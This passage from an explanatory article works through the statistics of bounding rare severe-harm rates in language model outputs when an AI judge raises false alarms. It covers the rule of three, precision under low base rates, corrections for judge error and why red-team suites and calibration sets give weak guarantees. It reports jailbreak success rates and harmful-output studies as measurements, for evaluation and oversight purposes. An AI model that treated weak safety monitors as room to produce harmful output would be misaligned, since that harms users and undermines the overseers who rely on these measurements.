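# Upper bounds on rare severe harm rates when the AI judge raises false alarms

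## What is being measured, and what does finding nothing prove?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, occasionally produce text that could do severe harm, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. Training makes such outputs rare. But at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query still means one harmful output a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Nobody can show by sampling that the rate is exactly zero. A company can instead hope to defend an upper bound, which is a ceiling on the true rate with a stated level of confidence.

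Experts could obtain such a bound by reading outputs, but they cannot read millions of them, so companies use a second AI model as a judge to label each output harmful or harmless. The judge is fast and cheap, but it makes mistakes. When severe harm is very rare, the judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real harms. The company then has to work out what the flags imply about the true rate of severe harm and how many outputs experts must still read. The reasoning starts from a simpler case, in which experts read a random sample and find nothing wrong.

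### The quantities

As an invented example, suppose that a model produces 10 million outputs and that 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are severely harmful. A judge flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the harmless outputs. Almost 10 million outputs are harmless, so that is about 100,000 false alarms.

| | Severely harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
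| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Most of the vocabulary comes from medical testing, where Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, set it out for a blood test and a very rare disorder. Carried over to a judge, the terms are these:

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm rate, θ | Share of all outputs that are truly severely harmful | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
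| Flag rate, f | Share of all outputs that the judge labels harmful | 1.00089% |
| Sensitivity, Se | Share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags | 90% |
| Specificity, Sp | Share of harmless outputs that the judge leaves unflagged | 99% |
| False-positive rate, 1 − Sp | Share of harmless outputs that the judge flags | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful | 0.09% (1 in 1,112) |
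| Missed-harm share, m | Share of unflagged outputs that are truly harmful | about 1 in 990,000 |

A company that runs this judge sees only the right-hand column of the first table. It knows that the judge flagged 100,089 outputs and left 9,899,911 unflagged, but not how many in each group are harmful. Experts can learn about the split by reading outputs, but if they start with the flagged ones, they will read more than a thousand, on average, for each real harm.

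### Choosing the unit

In the example, the unit is a single output, or one reply from the model. It could also have been a conversation or a user, and the choice changes the measured rate. Suppose the 10 million outputs come from 1 million conversations of ten outputs each. If the 100 harmful outputs are all in different conversations, 1 conversation in 10,000 contains severe harm. If they are instead all the outputs of just ten conversations, the figure is 1 in 100,000. The severe harm rate per output is the same in both cases.

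Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from a public test set called StrongREJECT to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The two set-ups also differ in how the model picks its words, since the single answer always took the most likely continuation and the repeated ones were random draws. The 74.0% is the share of requests that can produce a harmful answer, not the share of answers that are harmful.

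Published safety figures do not always distinguish the rate of harm per prompt from the rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the document Anthropic released with its Claude 2 model in 2023. That document reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur computes a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be computed because the document does not give the number of harmful ones. The published figures are consistent with anything from 4 to 20.

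Evaluators have to choose the unit before they draw a sample, because changing it afterwards changes both the number of harms and the number of trials.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that experts draw n outputs at random, read every one and find no severe harm. If the true rate is θ, a single output is harmless with probability 1 − θ, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − θ)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

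(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root gives the exact answer, θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms instead gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very nearly −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting operations with no serious complications. The approximation is fairly close even at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

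The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If a team repeated it many times on fresh samples, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be at or above the true rate. Statisticians call this frequency coverage. The bound is one-sided, meaning that the full 5% error allowance covers the risk of setting the ceiling too low, because a safety claim here needs only an upper limit on the harm rate. A two-sided 95% interval reserves half of that allowance for its lower end, so its upper end after a clean sample is higher, at about 3.7/n. Papers use both conventions, so it is worth checking which one a quoted figure uses.

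An upper bound limits how high a rate could plausibly be, but it does not estimate the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 paper. A long-used radiology dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye had caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk, while the best-fitting value is zero. Winkler and colleagues doubt that either number is a sensible basis for choosing between the dyes. The old dye would have had about a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the new dye's record is little evidence that it is safer.

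### When the sample contains a harm or two

The same reasoning works when the experts do find something. The bound is then the rate at which finding that many harms or fewer would have had a 5% chance. For one harm, the equation gains a term for the n ways in which exactly one output can be harmful:

(1 − θ)^n + nθ(1 − θ)^(n−1) = 0.05

Two harms add a further term, n(n − 1)/2 × θ²(1 − θ)^(n−2). The resulting bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, and the rule of three approximates its zero-harm case. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the two-sided version to a language model's repeated answers to one fixed prompt, and they note how abruptly the interval jumps with each harmful answer.

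Solving the one-sided equations for three sample sizes gives the following bounds:

| Harms found | Approximate bound | 520 outputs | 2,100 outputs | 300,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 0.14% (1 in 701) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.91% (1 in 110) | 0.23% (1 in 443) | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1.21% (1 in 83) | 0.30% (1 in 334) | 1 in 48,000 |

Finding one harm instead of none raises the bound by more than half, so a company will struggle to certify a rate that its model only just meets. In the invented example, a random sample of 300,000 outputs from such a model contains three harms on average and none only about 5% of the time. Finding three harms gives a bound of roughly 1 in 39,000, even though the true rate is 1 in 100,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 requires reading at least 300,000 outputs, and that will usually not be enough if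 the model's true rate is barely low enough to meet the claim.

### How far current test suites reach

Kaur applies this to red-team evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The table takes two of its sample sizes from her. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful prompts, has 520 prompts, and the largest suite she reviews has 2,100 questions. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, this shows, at best, that its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. A clean run on the larger suite would lower the bound to 0.14%. These bounds are calculated from the sizes of the suites, not from results of running them. The larger suite also consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so even the 0.14% would not be a rate of harmful outputs in the ordinary sense.

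Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a model would pass a suite the size of StrongREJECT (313 prompts) with no harm found 73.1% of the time, and one the size of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Reducing the chance of a false pass to below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites in the review contains.

A clean run of 520 prompts is still strong evidence against a harm rate as high as 1 in 100, because at that rate a model would get through all 520 without a harm only 0.5% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, the rate in the invented example, it would do so 99.5% of the time, and even a suite of 100,000 prompts would come up clean in 36.8% of runs. Kaur advises publishing the bound itself, such as "one in 174", instead of stating that testers observed no harmful outputs. I think that is clearly right, since the bound is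 easy to compute.

### What the bounds assume

All of these figures rest on random sampling, independent trials and perfect labels.

In a random sample, every output in the population the claim is about had the same chance of selection. A random draw from a company's own logs can meet this condition for the period the logs cover. A test suite cannot meet it for real use, because somebody wrote the prompts rather than drawing them from that use. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the suites match real attacks. Regardless of that measurement, a clean run on a suite puts no upper bound on harm in deployment if the harm is concentrated in a kind of request that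 the suite hardly includes.

Trials are not independent when many prompts are variants of one template, as is common in test suites. A model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. That would raise the bound from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation directly for any bound that a company publishes. Logs have the same problem, since one persistent user may account for a series of harmful outputs.

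The assumption of perfect labels is the one that fails as soon as a judge does the labelling. Nazeri and colleagues assume a "safety oracle", which in practice may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and their bounds apply to the rate at which this oracle reports harm. If the oracle errs, they are bounds on something other than the severe harm rate. Angell and colleagues likewise count as harmful whatever the StrongREJECT judge scores at 0.75 or more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation between what a judge reports and what is true, which in the symbols used here is

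f = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The flag rate includes both flags on real harms and false alarms. In the invented example, flags on real harms contribute 0.0009% and false alarms contribute 0.99999%. The flag rate is guaranteed to equal the severe harm rate only if the judge is perfect.

False alarms make a sample with no flags unlikely. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the judge would flag about five outputs in a random sample of 520 even if none were harmful, and it would flag none only about 0.5% of the time. If the judge has poor sensitivity, a lack of flags may mean only that it missed the harms.

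The judge's error rates are also not known in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that in realistic settings they have to be estimated from a separate calibration dataset. The rule of three limits how low an error rate such a dataset can establish. Smith and colleagues describe a blood test for a disorder that affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The test had produced no false alarms in 13,000 healthy babies, but by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 3 in 13,000, nearly 58 times the rate of the disorder. The next baby, the daughter of one of the authors, tested positive but was healthy.

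## Why do false alarms swamp real harms when harm is rare?

A positive result on a test for a very rare disorder is usually wrong, as it was for the newborn, because healthy babies vastly outnumber sick ones. Harmless outputs likewise vastly outnumber severely harmful ones, so even if a judge's false-positive rate is low, it applies to almost every output the model produces, while the judge's sensitivity applies only to the handful that are severely harmful.

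### Where the flags come from

The flag rate, as given earlier, is the sum of flags on real harms and false alarms. Each term multiplies a share of the outputs, harmful or harmless, by the judge's chance of flagging them:

f = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Precision is the first term's share of the total:

precision = θ × Se / [θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)]

In the invented example this gives the 0.09% listed earlier. It is easier to see what drives the result if we divide the flags on real harms by the false alarms:

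real harms / false alarms = θ/(1 − θ) × Se/(1 − Sp)

The first factor depends only on the model and the second only on the judge. Here the second factor is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so the judge is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one. But harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99,999 to 1, so false alarms outnumber correctly flagged harms by about 1,111 to 1.

The next table gives the precision of a judge with 90% sensitivity:

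| Severe harm rate | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.89% | 8.3% |

Precision stays roughly the same when the harm rate and the false-positive rate both fall tenfold, which is why similar figures recur along the diagonals. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.9991% for half its flags to be correct. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since catching all 100 harmful outputs instead of 90 would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

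People tend to overlook the base rate of harm and assume that a flag from an accurate judge is probably right. This is the base-rate fallacy, and it matters even when harm is not very rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 8% of queries are malicious, only 44% of its flags are correct.

Some judges do much worse. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check citations, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0% when 2% of entries are faulty, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. This implies that the model was only about twice as likely to flag a faulty entry as a sound one. This ratio ranks tools the same way at any harm rate, so a benchmark can identify the better judge even if faulty entries are far more common in it than in real use. However, the benchmark can't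 directly show what share of that judge's flags will be correct in real use.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem in production. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of its AI judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. The team then rewrote many of the judges' instructions so that only clear failures counted, and chose a suitable model for each judge. For most kinds of failure, it also required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct.

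That is a large improvement, and the judges caught more real failures than before. But with 21 judges each assessing 2,482 cases, there was still only roughly one confirmed failure and one false alarm per 1,200 judgements. Precision was therefore 49%, close to the table's figure for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a specificity of 99.9%. Many of the confirmed failures were cut-off or malformed replies, which are much more common than severe harm. With the same false-positive rate and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be about 1%.

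### Working back to the harm rate

A company that wants the rate of severe harm, rather than a list of suspicious outputs, can't use the flag rate on its own, which in the example is 1,001 times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the flag rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. For the example judge, this threshold is 9.1%, the rate at which false alarms and missed harms are equal in number.

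Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, made the same complaint about medical screening and supplied a correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the flag-rate equation. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives

f = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the corrected estimate, written with a hat to distinguish it from the true rate:

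θ̂ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, so it measures how much the flag rate exceeds the rate expected if every output were harmless. The denominator is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. If the denominator is zero, the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, and the flags contain no information about the harm rate.

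In the example, 10 million harmless outputs would have produced 100,000 flags on average, and the judge raised 100,089, an excess of 89. Dividing 89 by 0.89 gives the correct number of harmful outputs, 100. But this estimate depends on just 89 flags out of more than 100,000, and the example assumes that the number of false alarms was exactly average. In reality, that number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 315, several times the excess, even if the company knew the judge's error rates perfectly.

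### A hundredth of a percentage point

The company will not know the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose it believes the judge's specificity is 99.01% when it is 99.00%. It then expects 99,000 flags from harmless outputs instead of 100,000, so the excess of actual flags over expected ones grows from 89 to 1,089. The corrected estimate rises to 1,223 harmful outputs, about 12 times the truth. If the company believes the specificity is 98.99%, it expects 101,000 flags, which is more than the judge raised, so the estimate is negative.

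| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated harmful outputs | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.00% (true) | 90% (true) | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.01% | 90% | 1,223 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 98.99% | 90% | −1,024 | Negative |
| 99.00% | 80% | 113 | 1 in 89,000 |
| 99.00% | 50% | 182 | 1 in 55,000 |

Mistaking a sensitivity of 90% for one of 50% does not even double the estimate. The derivatives of the corrected estimate, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses to work out its variance, explain the difference:

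∂θ̂/∂Sp = (1 − θ̂) / (Se + Sp − 1)

∂θ̂/∂Se = −θ̂ / (Se + Sp − 1)

When harm is rare, 1 − θ̂ is almost exactly 1, so a small error in specificity shifts the estimate by nearly the same amount whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The derivative with respect to sensitivity contains θ̂ itself, so an error in sensitivity only scales the estimate, and a tiny rate stays tiny. In the example, a small error in specificity changes the estimate 99,999 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. Overstating specificity by 0.00089 percentage points, about 9 false alarms per million outputs, doubles the estimate, and understating it by the same amount reduces the estimate to zero.

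For a safety claim, understating the judge's specificity is the worse error, because the company then attributes flags on real harms to false alarms and reports too little harm. Overstating the specificity leads it to report too much harm, which is embarrassing for the company but errs on the side of caution.

A negative estimate at least makes the mistake visible. As Edwards and colleagues explain, it means that no harm rate could have produced the observed flag rate with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Leaving chance variation aside, a flag rate of 1.00089% rules out any specificity below 98.99911%, provided that the judge does better than chance, but it does not rule out a higher one. The code published with *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* replaces negative estimates with zero. That may be reasonable for common outcomes, but for a rare harm it would replace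 a sign that the specificity is wrong with an apparent finding of no harm.

Medical researchers have had this problem with much more common conditions. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. They took the test's specificity from a separate study of 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

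In a better-known case from April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%, and after adjusting for who had taken part, the researchers put the infection rate at 2.5% to 4.2%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, objected that this estimate did not properly account for uncertainty in the test's specificity. Earlier trials of the test had found 2 false positives among 401 people known to be negative. By the method used above for samples with two harms, the false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.6%, enough to account for all 50 positives. The data were therefore weak evidence that infections were widespread, though they did not show that infections were absent.

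An AI judge's specificity can also change suddenly. Rohlfs and colleagues report that when a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team found that the measurement had changed, not the quality of the outputs. A shift that large is easy to spot, but a shift of a hundredth of a percentage point is not, and it would be enough to ruin the estimate in the example.

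### Why a common harm is easier to measure

Judge errors distort the estimated harm rate far less when the harm is common. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 language models 631 requests to design toxins. An AI judge first sorted the responses into refusals and compliant answers. The researchers then counted the responses that contained a biologically plausible protein sequence which a separate program predicted to be toxic. On 200 responses that humans had also labelled, the judge mistook 7 of 94 refusals for compliance and 13 of 106 compliant answers for refusals.

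To see how much such mistakes mattered, Quan and colleagues recalculated the results 10,000 times, each time randomly altering the judge's labels according to its measured error rates. The model with the highest rate of predicted toxins scored 50.7%, with a 95% interval of 49.2% to 51.9%. For a model that scored 6.3%, the interval was 4.8% to 7.5%. Each interval extended at most 1.5 percentage points from the score, which is 3% of the higher rate and 24% of the lower one. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, an error of 1.5 points would be 1,500 times that rate.

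The 1.5 points should not be applied to other judges. This judge labels refusal rather than harm, and later stages catch many of its mistakes. A refusal it misses usually contains no protein sequence, so it never reaches the final count. When a judge's label is final, nothing removes its false alarms. The simulation, as Quan and colleagues describe it, also treats the measured error rates as exact, although 7 mistakes in 94 refusals are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 15%.

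The contrast holds without their simulation, because it follows from the corrected estimate. Dividing the derivative for specificity by θ̂ gives the error as a share of the rate, and that share is proportional to (1 − θ̂)/θ̂. This ratio is about 1 when half the outputs are harmful and 99,999 when 1 in 100,000 is. Applying the example judge to four harm rates, and making one mistake at a time, gives the following errors:

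| True harm rate | Specificity taken as 99.01%, not 99% | Sensitivity taken as 80%, not 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.7% | Estimate 0.01% too high | Estimate 13% too high |
| 6.3% | 0.17% too high | 13% too high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% too high | 13% too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,123% too high | 13% too high |

Sensitivity deserves at least as much attention as specificity when a harm is common. But at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a drop of 0.01 percentage points in specificity adds nearly as many false alarms as a drop of 10 percentage points in sensitivity adds missed harms.

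Pinterest measures harms at the rare end of this range, using an AI model to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* and calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false and nearly doubles the measured rate. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by no more than the share the model misses. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a limit on how many violations the model may miss. Its experts usually find that the remaining false positives are borderline material, so an inflated rate still gives the company some information about what users see. It is less useful for bounding severe harm, where borderline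 outputs don't count.

Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented example, the false-positive rate is 99.9% of the measured rate, so the correction is necessary. But the correction is also least reliable in this case, because the company would have to know the judge's specificity to within a few false alarms per million outputs.

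## What upper bound can flag counts alone support?

A company that cannot trust the corrected estimate can still state an upper bound by replacing the unknown specificity with the value that gives the highest harm rate.

### The ceiling

The corrected estimate rises with the assumed specificity, which cannot exceed 100%. With Sp = 1 the formula reduces to a ceiling:

θ ≤ f/Se

Simple counting gives the same result. The number of harmful outputs would be highest if all 100,089 flags in the example were real harms. If the judge catches 90% of harms, that maximum is 100,089/0.9 = 111,210. This is 1.1% of all outputs, or 1 in 90, which is about 1,100 times the true rate.

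*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) applies the same division to early COVID-19 data. Stoye assumed that the tests had perfect specificity and a sensitivity between 70% and 95%, so the infection rate among the people tested lay between the positive rate divided by 0.95 and the positive rate divided by 0.70. A company that knows only that its judge catches at least 70% of harms would also divide by 0.70, which raises the upper bound in the example to 1.4%. Stoye's lower limit fails if the tests raise false alarms, but the upper limit still holds because false alarms inflate the positive rate.

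Running the judge on more than 10 million outputs would barely lower the upper bound, because chance variation in the flag rate already adds less than 0.01 percentage points. The bound stays high because very different harm rates can produce the same flag rate, as *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on disease surveys, points out. A flag rate of 1.00089% could come from a harmless model and a judge with a false-positive rate of 1.00089%, or from a model with 1.1% harmful outputs and a judge that never raises a false alarm.

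The upper bound is much more useful when flags are rare. In *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, Riley, Atchison and colleagues (2021) planned a home-testing programme for England, assuming 100% specificity and 65% sensitivity. If all 476 tests in a local area came back negative, they could exclude an infection rate above 1.2% there. That figure is the two-sided limit for a sample with no positives, about 3.7/n, divided by the sensitivity of 0.65. Assuming perfect specificity doesn't loosen this bound, because a survey with no positives has no false positives. In the invented example, the same assumption makes the bound much looser, because 99.9% of the flags are false.

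A company might therefore do better with a stricter judge. Suppose it rewrites the judge's instructions so that the judge catches only 50 of the 100 harms but flags only 1 harmless output in 100,000. The judge then raises about 150 flags, and the ceiling is 150/0.5 = 300 harmful outputs, or 1 in 33,000. That is only three times the true number, and the company needs no evidence about specificity to claim it. It does need evidence that sensitivity is at least 50%, and a stricter judge may miss whole kinds of harm. Unnasch, Golden and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostics for onchocerciasis in the era of elimination*, recommend the same trade for surveys of river blindness (onchocerciasis), a parasitic disease, because lower sensitivity only increases the number of people to test proportionally, whereas poor specificity makes low infection rates very hard to measure.

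### Getting below the ceiling

If the company keeps the original judge, it can lower the bound only by showing that many of the flags are false alarms. To do that, it needs a lower limit on the false-positive rate, which is the same as an upper limit on specificity.

Calibration studies usually focus on the lower limit of a test's specificity, but an upper bound on harm depends on the upper limit. Klumpp-Thomas, Kalish and colleagues (2021), in *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, ran an antibody test on 300 blood samples collected before 2019 and found no false positives. Their 95% interval for specificity was 98.78% to 100%. The lower limit matters to researchers who want to show that the infections they find are real. If an AI judge likewise raises no false alarms on outputs confirmed to be harmless, the upper limit of its specificity is 100%,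 and the upper bound on harm does not fall.

The judge in the example would flag about 3 of 300 confirmed harmless outputs, which is limited evidence of false alarms. The next table assumes the judge flags exactly 1% of the confirmed harmless outputs. It shows the lowest false-positive rate compatible with that result at one-sided 95% confidence, and the upper bound on the severe harm rate that the correction formula then gives.

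| Confirmed harmless outputs | Lower limit on false-positive rate | Upper bound on severe harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 in 90 |
| 300 | 0.27% | 1 in 123 |
| 10,000 | 0.84% | 1 in 560 |
| 100,000 | 0.949% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.984% | 1 in 5,200 |
| 2,700,000 | 0.990% | 1 in 8,200 |

Progress is slow because the uncertainty in the false-positive rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Write a for the false-positive rate and n for the number of confirmed harmless outputs. When a is small, the standard error of the measured rate is about √(a/n), and the one-sided 95% limit lies 1.645 standard errors below the measured rate. If the company wants this margin to be no larger than its target bound t, it needs

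1.645 × √(a/n) = t, which gives n ≈ 2.7 × a/t²

If the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, supporting an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 from flag counts alone requires 2.7 million confirmed harmless outputs. By the rule of three, experts could support the same bound by reading about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs and finding no severe harm.

| Target bound | Outputs to read directly, if none is harmful | Confirmed harmless outputs, false-positive rate 1% | Confirmed harmless outputs, false-positive rate 0.1% |
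|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 | Few or none: the ceiling is already about 1 in 890 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.7 million | 270,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 270 million | 27 million |

The formula somewhat understates how many calibration outputs are needed. In the example, 2.7 million outputs support a bound of 1 in 8,200, not 1 in 10,000, because the real harms and the judge's imperfect sensitivity reduce the margin to (t − θ)(Se + Sp − 1). Substituting this for t raises the requirement to 4.2 million. Allowing for chance variation in the false alarms among the 10 million outputs raises it to about 7 million, if the calibration outputs come from elsewhere. Even then, the company would establish the 1 in 10,000 bound only about half the time, because the measured false-positive rate is as likely to fall below 1% as above it. By comparison, a direct review of 30,000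 outputs would find no severe harms 74% of the time.

Calibration requires more reading than direct review when 2.7 × a/t² exceeds 3/t, which means the false-positive rate a is more than about 1.1 times the target t. If the false-positive rate is well below the target, the ceiling may be low enough that the company doesn't need to calibrate specificity. There is therefore almost no range in which calibration is useful and requires less reading than direct review.

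If experts calibrated the judge by reading 2.7 million outputs drawn at random from the company's traffic, they would also find about 27 severe harms. That count alone would support an upper bound of roughly 1 in 73,000, without the judge. Calibrating the judge's specificity therefore makes sense only if the company can obtain outputs it knows to be harmless without having experts read them.

### Outputs presumed harmless

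Medical researchers often have such a source. Klumpp-Thomas and colleagues used blood samples older than the virus, so nobody had to check them for infection. Handali and Pawitan (2012) note in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm disease of people and pigs, that known negative samples usually include some from healthy people in countries without the disease.

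A company has no obvious equivalent, but it does have ordinary traffic, and in the example 99.999% of that is harmless. It is tempting to treat all of it as harmless and use it to measure the judge's specificity. But the judge flags a share f of the traffic, so the company would record a false-positive rate of f and a specificity of 1 − f. The numerator of the corrected estimate is then

f + (1 − f) − 1 = 0

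Because the company assumes that there is no harm when it measures the false-positive rate, the corrected harm rate is zero whatever the model does. If 1% of outputs were severely harmful, the judge would flag 1.89% of the traffic, the company would record a false-positive rate of 1.89%, and the estimate would still be zero.

The problem does not disappear if the calibration set is merely cleaner than the traffic. Suppose that a share c of the supposedly harmless outputs is in fact harmful. The judge flags a share a + c(Se − a) of them, and putting that into the correction formula in place of the true false-positive rate gives

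θ̂ = (θ − c)/(1 − c)

Harm left in the calibration set therefore lowers the estimate by almost the same amount. In the example, one harmful output per 100,000 in that set is enough to reduce the estimated harm rate to zero. If the company calibrates on last month's traffic, c is last month's harm rate, and the estimate is roughly the change since then. A model that was equally dangerous in both months would get an estimate of zero. Expert confirmation has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because harms the experts miss stay in the set.

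Stoye criticises a related assumption in earlier work on COVID-19 by Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Under that assumption, the upper bound on the infection rate could not fall below 40%, even if nobody tested positive. Presuming traffic harmless errs in the opposite direction, but it also fixes part of the answer before the analyst looks at the data. Stoye prefers to assume bounds on the test's sensitivity, which do not directly restrict the infection rate.

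Even a clean calibration set can give the wrong false-positive rate if its outputs differ from ordinary ones. People who test judges often include difficult cases, such as a harmless chemistry answer that resembles a dangerous one. A judge will probably raise more false alarms on those than on ordinary traffic, so the company would overstate the false-positive rate and set its bound too low. With a set of bland outputs, the company would understate the rate, which is safer but leaves the bound close to the ceiling.

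Specificity varies between settings in medicine too. Unnasch and colleagues report that the product insert for a rapid river-blindness test lists a specificity of 99.0%, but published studies of early prototypes found it to be 1 to 2 percentage points lower. If a judge's false-positive rate changed that much between calibration and use, the change would be at least 100 times a target harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

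### Cut-offs in disease elimination

Programmes that try to eliminate a disease have to decide when infection is rare enough to stop, and they often rely on tests that raise false alarms. Handali and Pawitan calculate the largest number of positive tests that is still compatible with a target infection rate. In the symbols used here, their equation is

U + z√U = N[(1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)t]

N is the number of tests, t is the target rate, and z sets the confidence level (1.645 for a one-sided 95%). The right-hand side is the average number of positives, true and false, that the survey would produce if the infection rate were exactly at the target. The left-hand side is an upper confidence limit on the average number of positives when the survey finds U. If the survey finds fewer than U positives, the programme can claim that the rate is below the target.

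Handali and Pawitan consider an antibody test for tapeworm infection with a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 94%. A survey of 500 people must find fewer than 15 positives to show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people are infected. But 500 uninfected people would produce 20 false positives on average, so a region with no infection would pass only 15.1% of the time. Testing 5,000 people raises the pass rate to 79.8%.

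The rule assumes that the test's error rates are known. Applying it to the invented example, with a target of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, shows how much the result depends on that assumption. The judge's true false-positive rate is 1% in every row.

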